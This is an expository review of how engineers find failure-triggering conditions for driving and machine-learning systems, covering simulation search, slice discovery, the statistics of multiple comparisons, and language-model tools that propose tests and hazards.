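How much a regulator hears about a failure depends partly on whether the car hit anything. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision with a child in Santa Monica on the day it happened, and filed a compulsory report five days later. Waymo's cars caused no collisions when they illegally passed school buses. Waymo's monitoring detected one of these passes on 22 September 2025, but NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

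The counts also differ. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations, whereas School Bus Fleet reported that officials in Texas counted at least 19 illegal passes. A list of triggering conditions based on official records will therefore tend to over-represent conditions that lead to a crash or occur in front of a camera, although a near miss can reveal the same insufficiency.

Records also come too late to protect the first people who meet a condition, and they omit any condition that no car has met. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, treats such complete ignorance as a separate type of uncertainty and argues that engineers can never entirely rule it out for cars on open roads. More driving helps, but 50,000 trips along the route in Tempe had not led Uber to correct how its software handled a change in an object's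 classification.

Engineers can at least turn each recorded failure into a test and run it on every new version of the software. This catches old failures that return, but a new version can also fail in a situation that the previous one handled well. Before August 2025, engineers reading Waymo's records would have had little reason to suspect the rule about priority vehicles, because it had been in the software without causing this behaviour. Somebody would have had to test the new release around stopped school buses to find the conflict before customers rode in the cars.

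## Algorithms that search for failures and describe what they share, from 2018

Engineers who learn from accident records have to wait for accidents to happen. In a simulator, they can test the same software in thousands of situations without hurting anyone, and a search algorithm can use earlier results to choose which situations to try next. If the algorithm only finds crashes, a tester can rerun each one on the next version of the software, but can't tell whether 700 crashes come from many different weaknesses or the same one.

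Researchers have therefore added a second stage, in which the computer finds what the failures have in common and describes it in terms a person can read. A statement such as "the car hits slow pedestrians on bends" is a potential triggering condition, like an entry on an expert's list. A tester can write new tests from it, and an engineer can ask why it would be true. Related algorithms look for patterns in a team's existing test data and don't need a simulator.

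### A search that learns where the crashes are

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, worked with IEE, a Luxembourg company that develops sensing systems for cars, to test an emergency brake for pedestrians. Nine variables describe each simulated scenario. Four concern the surroundings: rain or snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road. The other five are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position, which takes two numbers. The surroundings alone allow 11,242 combinations. A simulation takes about 1.2 minutes, so running each combination once would take more than nine days, even with the other five variables held fixed.

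The researchers first defined a failure. They called a scenario critical if the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the sensor's field of view, the system was more than 50 per cent certain that it had detected a pedestrian, and the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

1. The computer simulates 100 varied scenarios and gives each three scores: how close the pedestrian came to the field of view, how certain the system was, and how fast the car was going when it hit the pedestrian.
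2. It favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on one score while at least matching them on the others. It makes new scenarios by blending the speeds and positions of two old ones and by changing some values at random, and repeats this for five rounds.
3. It labels every scenario so far as critical or not critical. It then builds a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the nine variables that separates the two groups as well as possible.
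4. It finds the branches in which more than half of the scenarios are critical and runs another five rounds of search inside each, skipping any that are already at least 95 per cent critical. Then it rebuilds the tree from all the scenarios, and continues until time runs out.

Each branch of the tree is a rule. One early tree sorted 1,200 scenarios, and the table follows one of its branches.

| Conditions | Scenarios | Share that are critical |
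|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21% |
| The road bends, with a radius of 10 to 40 metres | 564 | 41% |
| The pedestrian also moves at 7.2 km/h or more, in a direction below 218.6° | 230 | 69% |

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary evolutionary search, running each for 24 hours and repeating the comparison 15 times. The ordinary search found 411 distinct critical scenarios in total, and the search with decision trees found 731, or 78 per cent more. The rules also became more specific, with the critical regions covering an average of 17.2 per cent of all possible scenarios in the first trees and 3.5 per cent in the last.

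By the end, the trees correctly classified 89 per cent of the critical scenarios, up from 50 per cent. But this figure comes from the same scenarios used to build the trees, so it measures how well the rules summarise past simulations. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues say they don't use the trees to make predictions. An engineer who acts on a rule, however, is treating it as a prediction and should first test it on new scenarios.

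Three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the research, examined the rules from the best-fitting tree. Two of the rules concerned cars travelling at more than about 36 km/h on a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 metres. One covered slow pedestrians walking in a wide range of directions, and the other covered faster pedestrians walking in a much narrower range. The engineers found this plausible, because a pedestrian on a bend enters the camera's field of view late. They also identified fitting a camera with a wider view, adding a second camera or warning drivers to slow down on bends in residential areas as possible solutions.

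The definition of failure affects what such a search can find. A crash in which the camera never recognised the pedestrian did not count as critical, because the system had to be more than 50 per cent certain. The algorithm also favoured scenarios with high certainty. This may be partly why the published rules mention bends and walking speeds but not fog. To find out when its camera misses people, a team would need to change the definition and search again.

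### From failing photographs to a written rule

Testers can easily build a decision tree from simulated images because the simulator provides the exact value of everything it draws. Photographs from a real car come without these values, so a tester who sees that the network got a picture wrong would still have to work out, for example, that the driver's head was turned 52 degrees and that a shadow covered one eye.

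Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed SEDE, a method that uses a simulator to describe a neural network's failures on photographs (*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, 2022). They tried it on three of the networks that IEE was studying for monitoring drivers. Two sort pictures of a head into nine poses, and the third finds 27 points on a face.

SEDE first groups the photographs that a network got wrong. For each one, it calculates how much each neuron contributed to the output and records the result as a heatmap. It puts photographs with similar heatmaps in the same cluster, assuming that the network got them wrong for the same reason. SEDE produced 31 clusters across the three networks.

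The computer then searches for simulator settings that produce pictures belonging to each cluster. It measures how far a simulated picture's heatmap is from that of the most central photograph and divides this by the radius of the cluster. If the result, d, is 1 or less, the picture belongs to the cluster. The search tries to make the following score as low as possible:

score = d, if d is more than 1
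score = similarity to the nearest other picture in the set, if d is 1 or less

Similarity never exceeds 1, so a picture inside the cluster always scores better than one outside it. Once the pictures are inside, the search makes them as different from each other as it can. Without this step, the search might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, and eye colour would appear to matter.

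Next, one search looks for pictures close to these that make the network fail, and another looks for a very similar picture that the network gets right. A rule-learning program can use these near-identical pairs to find where success turns into failure. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees and succeeds below 13.34 degrees. In between, it fails if the head is turned by more than 30 degrees and also tilted by more than 60.

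The rule learner leaves out anything that the failing and successful pictures share. If everyone in both groups is looking up, the rule won't mention it, even though looking up may contribute to the failures. SEDE therefore adds the range of every setting that the rule omits.

The search produced suitable pictures for 27 of the 31 clusters, while two existing search algorithms did so for 23 and 26. The researchers dropped another cluster because they found no failing pictures for it, which left 26 rules. To check each rule, they generated 500 new simulated pictures that matched it. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network did significantly worse on these pictures than on random simulated ones. They also retrained the networks on pictures that matched the rules and tested them on real photographs.

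| | Head pose, simpler simulator | Head pose, detailed simulator | Points on the face, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random simulated pictures | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on pictures matching a rule | 6.2% to 79.8% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 2.0% to 39.2% |
| Accuracy on photographs, before retraining | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| After retraining on random pictures | 44.3% | 55.6% | 77.4% |
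| After retraining on pictures matching the rules | 56.2% | 69.7% | 86.1% |

Retraining on random pictures made two of the networks worse, so the improvement did not come simply from having more pictures. The improvement is indirect evidence that the rules describe something about real failures as well as simulated ones. But the researchers measured it on the same photographs that had supplied the failures, and for the head-pose networks these all showed one person, so the gains could be smaller for other drivers.

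The table also shows how much a simulator can differ from reality. The first network classified 87 per cent of simulated heads correctly but only 52 per cent of photographed ones. The network that finds points on the face did worse on the simulated pictures. A failure rate from a simulator is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the road, even if the rule describing the failures is sound.

### Finding groups of errors in existing test data

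Many teams have no simulator but have thousands of labelled test pictures and a record of which ones their model got wrong. They can use these for slice discovery, the search for a describable group of inputs on which the model does unusually badly. The search is hard when nobody has labelled the feature that matters. In one case, models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often missed patients without a drain, and a hospital's records may not show who had one.

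*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method. The first step uses a model such as CLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, to turn each picture and phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding of a picture of a snowy road ends up close to that of the words "snowy road".

The second step sorts the pictures into slices. The computer assumes that each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions by the model under test. It adjusts the slices to fit the data as well as possible. For each picture, the fit to a slice is

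P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

The exponent γ sets the balance between grouping pictures by appearance and grouping them by type of error. With a suitable value, one slice might contain pictures of moose at dusk that the detector missed, and another might contain pictures of horses that it mistook for moose.

In the third step, the computer finds a description for the slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding for the most common class. For a slice of missed moose at dusk, subtracting the average moose embedding should leave something close to "dusk". The computer then picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

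To test Domino, the researchers needed known weaknesses, so they built 1,235 test cases with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made one kind of picture rare in the training data. In others, they gave one kind more wrong labels, or made two things occur together so that a model could mistake one for the other. Domino found 36 per cent of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It gave the exact name of the slice in about 35 per cent of cases with photographs.

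A simple comparison method, which only sorted pictures by type of result, such as misses or false alarms, did better than Domino's second step on photographs in which two things occurred together. Domino also missed almost two-thirds of the weaknesses that the researchers had planted, so a team can't treat a clean report as proof that its model has no weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

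Slices are easier to describe when the data come in a table, because the columns already have names. IBM Research's *Managing the risk in AI* presents FreaAI, a system that searches such data for readable slices with many errors. In its example, a bank's model makes too many mistakes on loan applications from people aged 45 to 60 who live on the US East Coast. The bank could stop making automatic decisions for this group or train another model for it. IBM also suggests adding tabular data to datasets that lack it. A team testing a model on film reviews could add each film's age and length, and might find that the model does badly on reviews of films more than 15 years old and longer than 105 minutes. Both examples are illustrations for which IBM Research gives no measured results.

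### Eight errors expected, 24 found

Suppose a detector gets 4 per cent of its test pictures wrong, and a tool reports a slice of 200 pictures showing animals at dusk. At the overall rate, the slice should contain 8 errors, but it contains 24. If errors fell on pictures at random, the probability of finding at least 24 in this slice would be

P = Σ C(200, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(200 − k), summed from k = 24 to 200

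where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 200. The answer is about 0.0000019, or 1 in 520,000. A tester who had guessed in advance that dusk would be a problem, and checked nothing else, could be confident that the detector really does worse on these pictures.

But the tool examined many slices and reported the worst, rather than guessing in advance which would fail. Suppose each picture has 30 yes-or-no labels, such as dusk, rain or animal. There are 60 slices defined by the answer to one label, 1,740 defined by two and 32,480 defined by three, or 34,280 in total. The next table shows how many slices would look this bad by chance if each contained 200 pictures.

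| Errors in the slice | Probability for one slice | Expected among 1,000 slices | Expected among 34,280 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7% | 7 | 240 |
| 24 | 0.00019% | 0.002 | 0.07 |

A slice with twice the normal error rate is therefore weak evidence after a search of this size, since about 240 such slices would appear even if the detector had no particular weakness. The usual strict correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, typically 5 per cent, by the number of slices examined. For 34,280 slices this gives a limit of 0.0000015, and the slice with 24 errors just fails to meet it. With only 20 labels there would be 9,920 slices and a limit of 0.000005, and the same slice would pass. (The correction is stricter than necessary here because the slices overlap.)

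Domino uses the errors to decide where to draw its slices instead of going through a fixed list, so there is no obvious number to divide by. The simplest remedy is to collect 200 new pictures of animals at dusk and count the errors again. This tests a single slice that the tester chose beforehand, so even 16 errors would be good evidence. The pictures have to be independent, because 200 frames from one video of one moose provide little more evidence than a single picture.

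A slice that passes this test may still not reveal the cause of the failures. The pictures taken at dusk might all come from one car whose camera has a dirty lens. To find out, a tester could photograph the same animals at dusk and at noon with the same clean camera.

### What people make of the slices

Before a tester can collect new pictures, somebody has to describe what the slice shows. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people describe slices correctly. Earlier researchers had mostly written the descriptions on their own, without checking whether the model really did worse on the groups they described. Singla and colleagues had asked data scientists in industry to form hypotheses from slices, but had not checked those hypotheses either.

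Johnson and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students with some experience in machine learning. The model had to detect objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli in photographs. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 pictures and wrote down what kind of picture the model had trouble with. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which were which.

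The researchers then looked for other pictures that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. The students' hypotheses were correct 73 per cent of the time with Domino, 49 per cent with PlaneSpot and 35 per cent with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

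A hypothesis was no more likely to be correct when most of the pictures in a slice matched it. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all the hypotheses from the two tools. To see how a consistent slice can mislead, suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures of giraffes, 200 of them behind fences, and the model misses 10 per cent of giraffes whether there is a fence or not. A tool that gathers the 20 missed giraffes behind fences will display a perfectly consistent slice in which every picture is an error. Fences appear to cause the errors only because the tool has left out the 180 giraffes behind fences that the model detected.

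The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25 per cent of the slices from the two tools. For 30 per cent, they gave three different explanations. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from this disagreement by discussing several explanations for the same slice. They also propose tools that show people counterexamples, such as the detected giraffes, while they are still forming a hypothesis.

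These results may not apply to safety engineers, who know more about their cameras than the students knew about pictures of things like broccoli. The researchers also had to leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they couldn't find at least 15 matching pictures for each. Some of these hypotheses probably described rare situations, which are often the ones an error guesser most wants to know about. A team would have to take its own pictures to test such a hypothesis.

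### Conditions missing from the test data

Slice discovery can't find that a model performs poorly in snow if none of the test pictures shows snow. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) start by looking for such gaps in the test data. They adapt defect-based testing, a method for ordinary software that resembles ISTQB's fault attacks, to machine learning. Their version has four steps. Engineers choose a measure of the test data and identify the kind of defect it could reveal. They apply the measure and add pictures if the data fall short. They run the model on the new pictures to see whether its performance drops, which would reveal a weakness. Then they can repeat these steps with another measure.

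The researchers tested the method on a model that recognises stop signs, using a collection of German road signs, and on one that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. The test data for stop signs had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the pictures. The share of stop signs that the model missed rose from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent.

The railway pictures included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, such as a person and a fence, or 99.7 per cent. This measure of coverage counted only labels that people had chosen, and the weather labels were limited to sun, rain and cloud, so somebody had to think of testing fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the average overlap between the areas that the model marked and the correct ones fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent.

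The rule that good test pictures make the model do worse also has a weakness, because any kind of damage to a picture can satisfy it. Random noise reduced the overlap on the railway pictures to less than 5 per cent, but there was no comparison with people, who might also struggle to find the tracks. For stop signs, the researchers generated pictures that activated combinations of neurons the original test had not. The model missed 98.3 per cent of the signs in these pictures, but the pictures may not resemble anything a car would meet. Sahu and Carlan also added noise designed to make the model mistake other signs for stop signs, which worked in 25.8 per cent of cases. They say engineers should check whether such artificial pictures could occur in the operational design domain before relying on them.

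The snow and fog were artificial because collecting real pictures is slow. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic pictures can replace real ones. The 32.6 per cent figure therefore measures only the response to one artificial visual effect. The model's trouble with real snow is well supported but unconfirmed until someone tests it on photographs of stop signs in real snow.

### Where people still do better

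Like the ontology-based tests from Graz, a search can only combine what people have put into it. The simulations of the emergency brake always had one car and one pedestrian, both moving in straight lines, so the search could not have produced a woman pushing a bicycle. A similar limit may explain why SEDE had to drop one of the clusters for which it had found suitable pictures. Fahmy and colleagues think the model may have failed on the photographs in that cluster because the people in them wore jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw.

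*DeepHyperion* (2021) objects that the 2018 decision trees can use only the simulator's settings, which may not capture everything that matters about how the system behaves. The 2018 search also concentrates on regions where it has already found crashes and may leave others untested. DeepHyperion instead draws a map of features and tries to test as much of it as possible, including the parts that look safe. This reduces the risk of overlooking a region, but somebody still has to choose the features.

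Slice discovery has a similar limit. Domino can group pictures only by differences its embeddings represent, and can describe the resulting slices only with phrases on its list. The embeddings come largely from pictures and captions on the web. Eyuboglu and colleagues ask whether this makes a tool less likely to detect failures that affect under-represented groups, but did not test it.

In the method described in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction* (Heller and Gurung, 2022), a person first suggests a feature that might make a picture difficult, such as darkness. A statistical model then estimates, for each level of brightness, the score that the system should exceed on 90 per cent of pictures. The computer sets aside pictures whose poor scores are explained by darkness and keeps those that scored worse than their brightness would predict. A person examines these, thinks of another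 feature and writes a program to measure it, and the process repeats. Adee and colleagues used a similar approach to look for surprising scenes in recorded drives.

When Heller and Gurung tried the method on street scenes, the data already contained the features used in the first rules, and a computer could have applied those rules by itself. Later features are likely to need more human work. For example, a network may respond to fine patterns in a surface, but few data sets label texture.

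People also know about things that are not yet in the data. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of electric scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared on the roads. Anyone who had seen one in the street could have listed scooters as an edge case, even though no search of older pictures could have found them. Rahmani and colleagues treat lists from experts and searches of data as complementary, and say earlier reviews largely overlooked the experts.

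People's expectations can also expose a mistake in the search. Early results from the emergency brake did not include bends among the dangerous conditions. This surprised the researchers, who investigated and found an error in the sensor's output. The error had caused the computer to label some collisions as harmless, so the algorithm had searched for the wrong thing without any sign of trouble.

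## Language models that propose the tests, from 2020

A search algorithm can vary only the features people give it. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer whatever people type, so it can suggest features itself, such as moose, jewellery and electric scooters, that people have written about. Researchers first used language models only to fill in blanks in tests that people had designed. By 2022 the models were writing whole tests, and by 2026 researchers were asking them for dangerous situations for cars and robots.

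### CheckList and its grid

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language-processing software. The tester fills in a grid in which each row is a skill that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test. The researchers tried the method on several tasks, including sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, failed one test of each type.

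| Type of test | Example | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple input with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 19% to 54% |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replace one place name with another | 7% to 21% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Add "You are lame", which should not make the result more positive | 1% to 35% |

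Simple guesses could expose serious failures. All three services failed on at least 90 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, a research model, correctly labelled 91.5 per cent of the sentences with negation in a standard test set, but failed on 85 per cent of sentences like the one about the plane.

To produce many test sentences from one guess, the tester writes a template with blanks and a list of words for each blank. Three lists of ten words give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

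Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience of language software to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Each person had two hours, including instructions. One group got no help, another got the list of skills, and the third got both the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No help | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
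| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With the templates and the language model's suggestions, testers produced 40 times as many examples but found, on average, less than one additional bug each. Most of the improvement came from a list of about ten headings that people had written. The testers rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new person who rated the same bugs got nearly the same totals.

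The list also helped people who knew their system well. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service had already tested it extensively and fixed many faults that customers reported. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### AdaTest turns the suggestions into a loop

CheckList's users still had to think of every test. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave most of that work to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Their tool, AdaTest, works as follows:

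1. The tester picks a topic, such as statements about immigration, and supplies a few tests. The system under test may pass all of them.
2. AdaTest puts about seven tests from the topic into a prompt. It tends to place those closest to failing near the end, where they have most influence, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the system and sorts them by how badly it did.
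4. The tester reads the top few, rejects any that are invalid and files the others by topic. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

One tester was looking for negative restaurant reviews that a sentiment classifier would label positive. The first suggestion the tester accepted was "This is not good", and the classifier's confidence that it was positive was 0. Confidence rose to 0.28 for a complaint about the pizza, 0.60 for a similar one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

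GPT-3 only had to produce variations, and the scores showed which ones to pursue. It didn't have to predict that the last sentence would fool the classifier. Because the tester served as the oracle, GPT-3 could also be wrong about the correct answers. For example, it suggested "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that should not count as negative, and the tester ignored it.

Ten people with a background in machine learning used both AdaTest and CheckList and had eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In 80 sessions, only one person did worse with AdaTest, on one task and by a single failure.

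Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for acceptable political comments that an automated moderator would flag as toxic. They found ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as they did writing comments themselves with the moderator's score updating as they typed. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice improved results by at most 2.5 times, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

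These experiments gave people a topic and counted failures within it, so they show how quickly a tester can follow up a guess. They show less about whether AdaTest helps people decide where to look, but a case study gives some evidence that it does. A team at a software company was building a model to pick out tasks in emails, and had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training data to fix them. In an hour with AdaTest, two members of the team found many new bugs, some in topics they had never considered and some that they thought they had fixed. The team already had the same language model, so most of the improvement probably came from AdaTest's loop.

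The tester's background still mattered. When people wrote comments on behalf of the opposite political side, members of that side were half as likely to say they might post them. An error guesser who has never used a wheelchair may have the same difficulty judging which situations a wheelchair user would encounter.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to images. The tester describes a group of images in words, and the tool uses CLIP to find matching photographs in a huge collection from the web. A tester could type "moose at dusk" and check a detector on the results without taking new photographs.

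### What testers did with more control

AdaTest's users could steer GPT-3 only by giving it examples. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added to AdaTest a box for requests in plain language, a map of the topics covered so far and a "not sure" label for tests with no clear right answer. They also observed the work of six researchers who had long experience with harmful algorithms, and turned the researchers' strategies into reusable prompts, including one for listing the types of test in a given area.

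Six employees of a technology company then used the new tool, AdaTest++, for half an hour each and found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues compare this with rates from earlier studies of 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest. The extra features did not make people faster than they were with the original AdaTest, although the earlier testers had an easier job because they worked on one specific topic. The language model wrote 80 per cent of the failing tests in one task and 64 per cent in the other.

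The six people created 27 topics between them, and only two overlapped. So the old objection to error guessing, that its results depend on who does it, still applies when a language model writes most of the tests.

Some testers also looked only for evidence that supported their suspicions. One suspected that a sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences showing bias against them, but not for neutral sentences about them. Two others thought a chatbot was bad at arithmetic and didn't save the sums it got right. A language model makes this mistake easier to make, because it will produce as many examples that fit a suspicion as the tester requests.

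### Weaver suggests where to look

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that most earlier tools helped people write tests but not decide what to test. Testers tend to find one problem and keep searching near it. The paper's tool, Weaver, is meant to widen their search by showing them a map of the subject.

The tester types in a starting concept, such as "pedestrian". Weaver then asks a language model for related concepts, using 25 kinds of relation, such as types of the thing, places where it occurs and reasons for it. It repeats the questions for each answer, which gives a graph with two layers of concepts. The graph is too big to read, so Weaver picks about ten concepts to show first. It looks for the set with the highest score:

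score = sum of the distances between the chosen concepts + α × sum of their relevance

The distance between two concepts is large if their embeddings differ a lot. To measure relevance, another language model scores how natural a sentence is when it says that the concept often occurs in the context of the starting concept. The number α sets the balance between variety and relevance.

Suppose Weaver has to choose two of three concepts related to pedestrians, and α is 1. The relevance is 0.8 for wheelchairs, 0.7 for crutches and 0.5 for umbrellas.

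| Pair | Distance | Total relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchairs and crutches | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Wheelchairs and umbrellas | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Crutches and umbrellas | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Weaver would show wheelchairs and umbrellas. Crutches are more relevant than umbrellas, but a tester who is already thinking about wheelchairs is more likely to think of crutches unprompted. Checking every possible set would take too long with a large graph, so Weaver repeatedly removes the concept that contributes least until ten remain. The tester can expand any concept, ask for more or add new ones.

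Yang and colleagues first checked whether the graphs contained the concepts people already knew to be important. The pedestrian detection graph included 92 per cent of 146 concepts collected in earlier research, and the average over four subjects was 91 per cent. About a fifth of the links they sampled were invalid, including about a quarter of those for pedestrian detection.

Some of the missing concepts were very specific, such as an old photo in a set of hateful memes. Others combined two ideas that the graph usually contained separately, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. Omitting combinations such as snow at night is a serious problem for a safety engineer.

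Twenty graduate students then tested how well ChatGPT could identify a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student tested one subject with Weaver and the other without it, for half an hour each. They had AdaTest's suggestions both times, so the experiment measured only the effect of Weaver's map.

With Weaver, the students identified 57.6 per cent more concepts worth testing. To check that these concepts weren't too similar to one another, the researchers grouped similar ones into clusters. Students using Weaver covered 47.7 per cent more clusters, while those without it increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

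Students found about 11 failing tests with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues say that writing tests takes longer than thinking of concepts, and they expect Weaver's users to find more in longer sessions, as the others run out of ideas. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The experiment shows that Weaver broadens a list of guesses, which is useful only if somebody later runs the extra tests.

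Weaver also introduced a bias. Its users explored violence against women much more often than people who didn't use it, but rarely thought of women in science and engineering, possibly because they relied too heavily on what Weaver showed them. A team could avoid this by asking everyone to write down their own guesses before opening the tool.

### Asking for hazards on the road

Safety engineers can ask a language model for hazards before they have a working system to test, but judging the answers is difficult. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, found that researchers often judged generated driving scenarios by looking at selected examples. It mentions one study that used human experts as a baseline. It also lists weaknesses, including scenarios that lack depth and models' difficulty in capturing what caused a crash.

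Methods with a fixed set of questions, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), suit language models well. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models worked effectively through STPA's checklist of ways a command can be dangerous. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people assessed 50 dangerous commands that a model had listed for an example in the method's handbook. They judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless and five wrong. The model then suggested how such commands could arise, and people judged 49 of 50 suggestions correct and useful. The handbook is public, though, so the model may have seen the example and its solution during training.

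Asking a language model again doesn't necessarily make its list more complete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a system that automates the same analysis. With extra queries, the share of known dangerous commands that the system found levelled off at around 92 per cent, while the proportion of wrong entries rose steadily.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison in *SAFARI*, collecting 3,000 cases from real car projects in which certified engineers had analysed one malfunction, a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. The malfunction falls under ISO 26262 because something in the car is broken, but the models still had to describe how it becomes dangerous in a particular traffic situation.

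Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the situation and three solved examples. Another language model compared their answers with the engineers' and scored them from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed closely with human experts' scores on a sample. All nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events that leads to the accident was 0.20.

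The usual problem was missing context. In one case, the engineers wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while a model wrote that it accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The model's accident is plausible, but a tester would have to supply the slope and the distance. The situation printed with this example doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may not have had that information. Leaving out context is especially unhelpful under ISO 21448, where the context is usually the triggering condition.

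The models were also poor at deciding which hazards matter most. They classed 14.9 per cent of the hazards that needed a safety rating as needing none. When the researchers told them to explain their reasoning first, the share rose to 41 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk without supervision.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool whose developers applied it to itself. The hazards it listed included inventing or misapplying safety standards and changing its answers between runs without warning. A team that wants a repeatable record therefore has to save the list, because the same prompt may later produce a different one.

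### Running what the model suggests

A simulator quickly reveals which suggested tests cannot be run. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), language models turned descriptions into driving scenarios for a simulator. There, 87 per cent of GPT-4's scenarios ran, compared with 20 per cent of those from the older ChatGPT 3.5 and nearly 100 per cent of those from human experts. Many failures came from settings that were valid on their own but contradicted each other.

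A scenario that runs may reveal nothing new. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds crashes from written reports and runs them with Autoware, an open-source driving program. The number of traffic rules Autoware broke mostly matched the number of violations human assessors had counted. This is a useful way to turn old accidents into tests, but the guesses about what will cause a failure come from the accident reports.

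In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) let a language model choose the situations and then tested a simulated robot in them, to produce evidence for ISO 21448. The robot visits numbered tiles in a room while avoiding obstacles. It had learned to do this by trial and error over 15 million practice scenarios.

A language model small enough for a laptop proposes a layout and describes it in words. A second model criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator runs the layout and returns the results to the first model, which either varies a layout that caused trouble or tries something different. The models need detailed instructions. Without a description of the room, they made obstacles bigger than the rules allowed, and without a description of the robot, they put obstacles on its starting point.

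The researchers ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each and did the same with two sets of random layouts. The robot completed its task in 80 to 82 per cent of the random runs and in a smaller share of the runs with the language model's layouts. Judged by the robot's score, however, the model's typical layout was easier than a random one. The robot failed more often on the model's layouts because a small number of them were very hard.

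In one of the worst layouts, the robot collided with obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. The model's description mentions a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, then says the model cleared a path there to reduce crashes. The layout on which the robot did best sounded hard, because obstacles blocked the most direct routes. The models' descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which layouts would trouble the robot, and only the simulator showed this.

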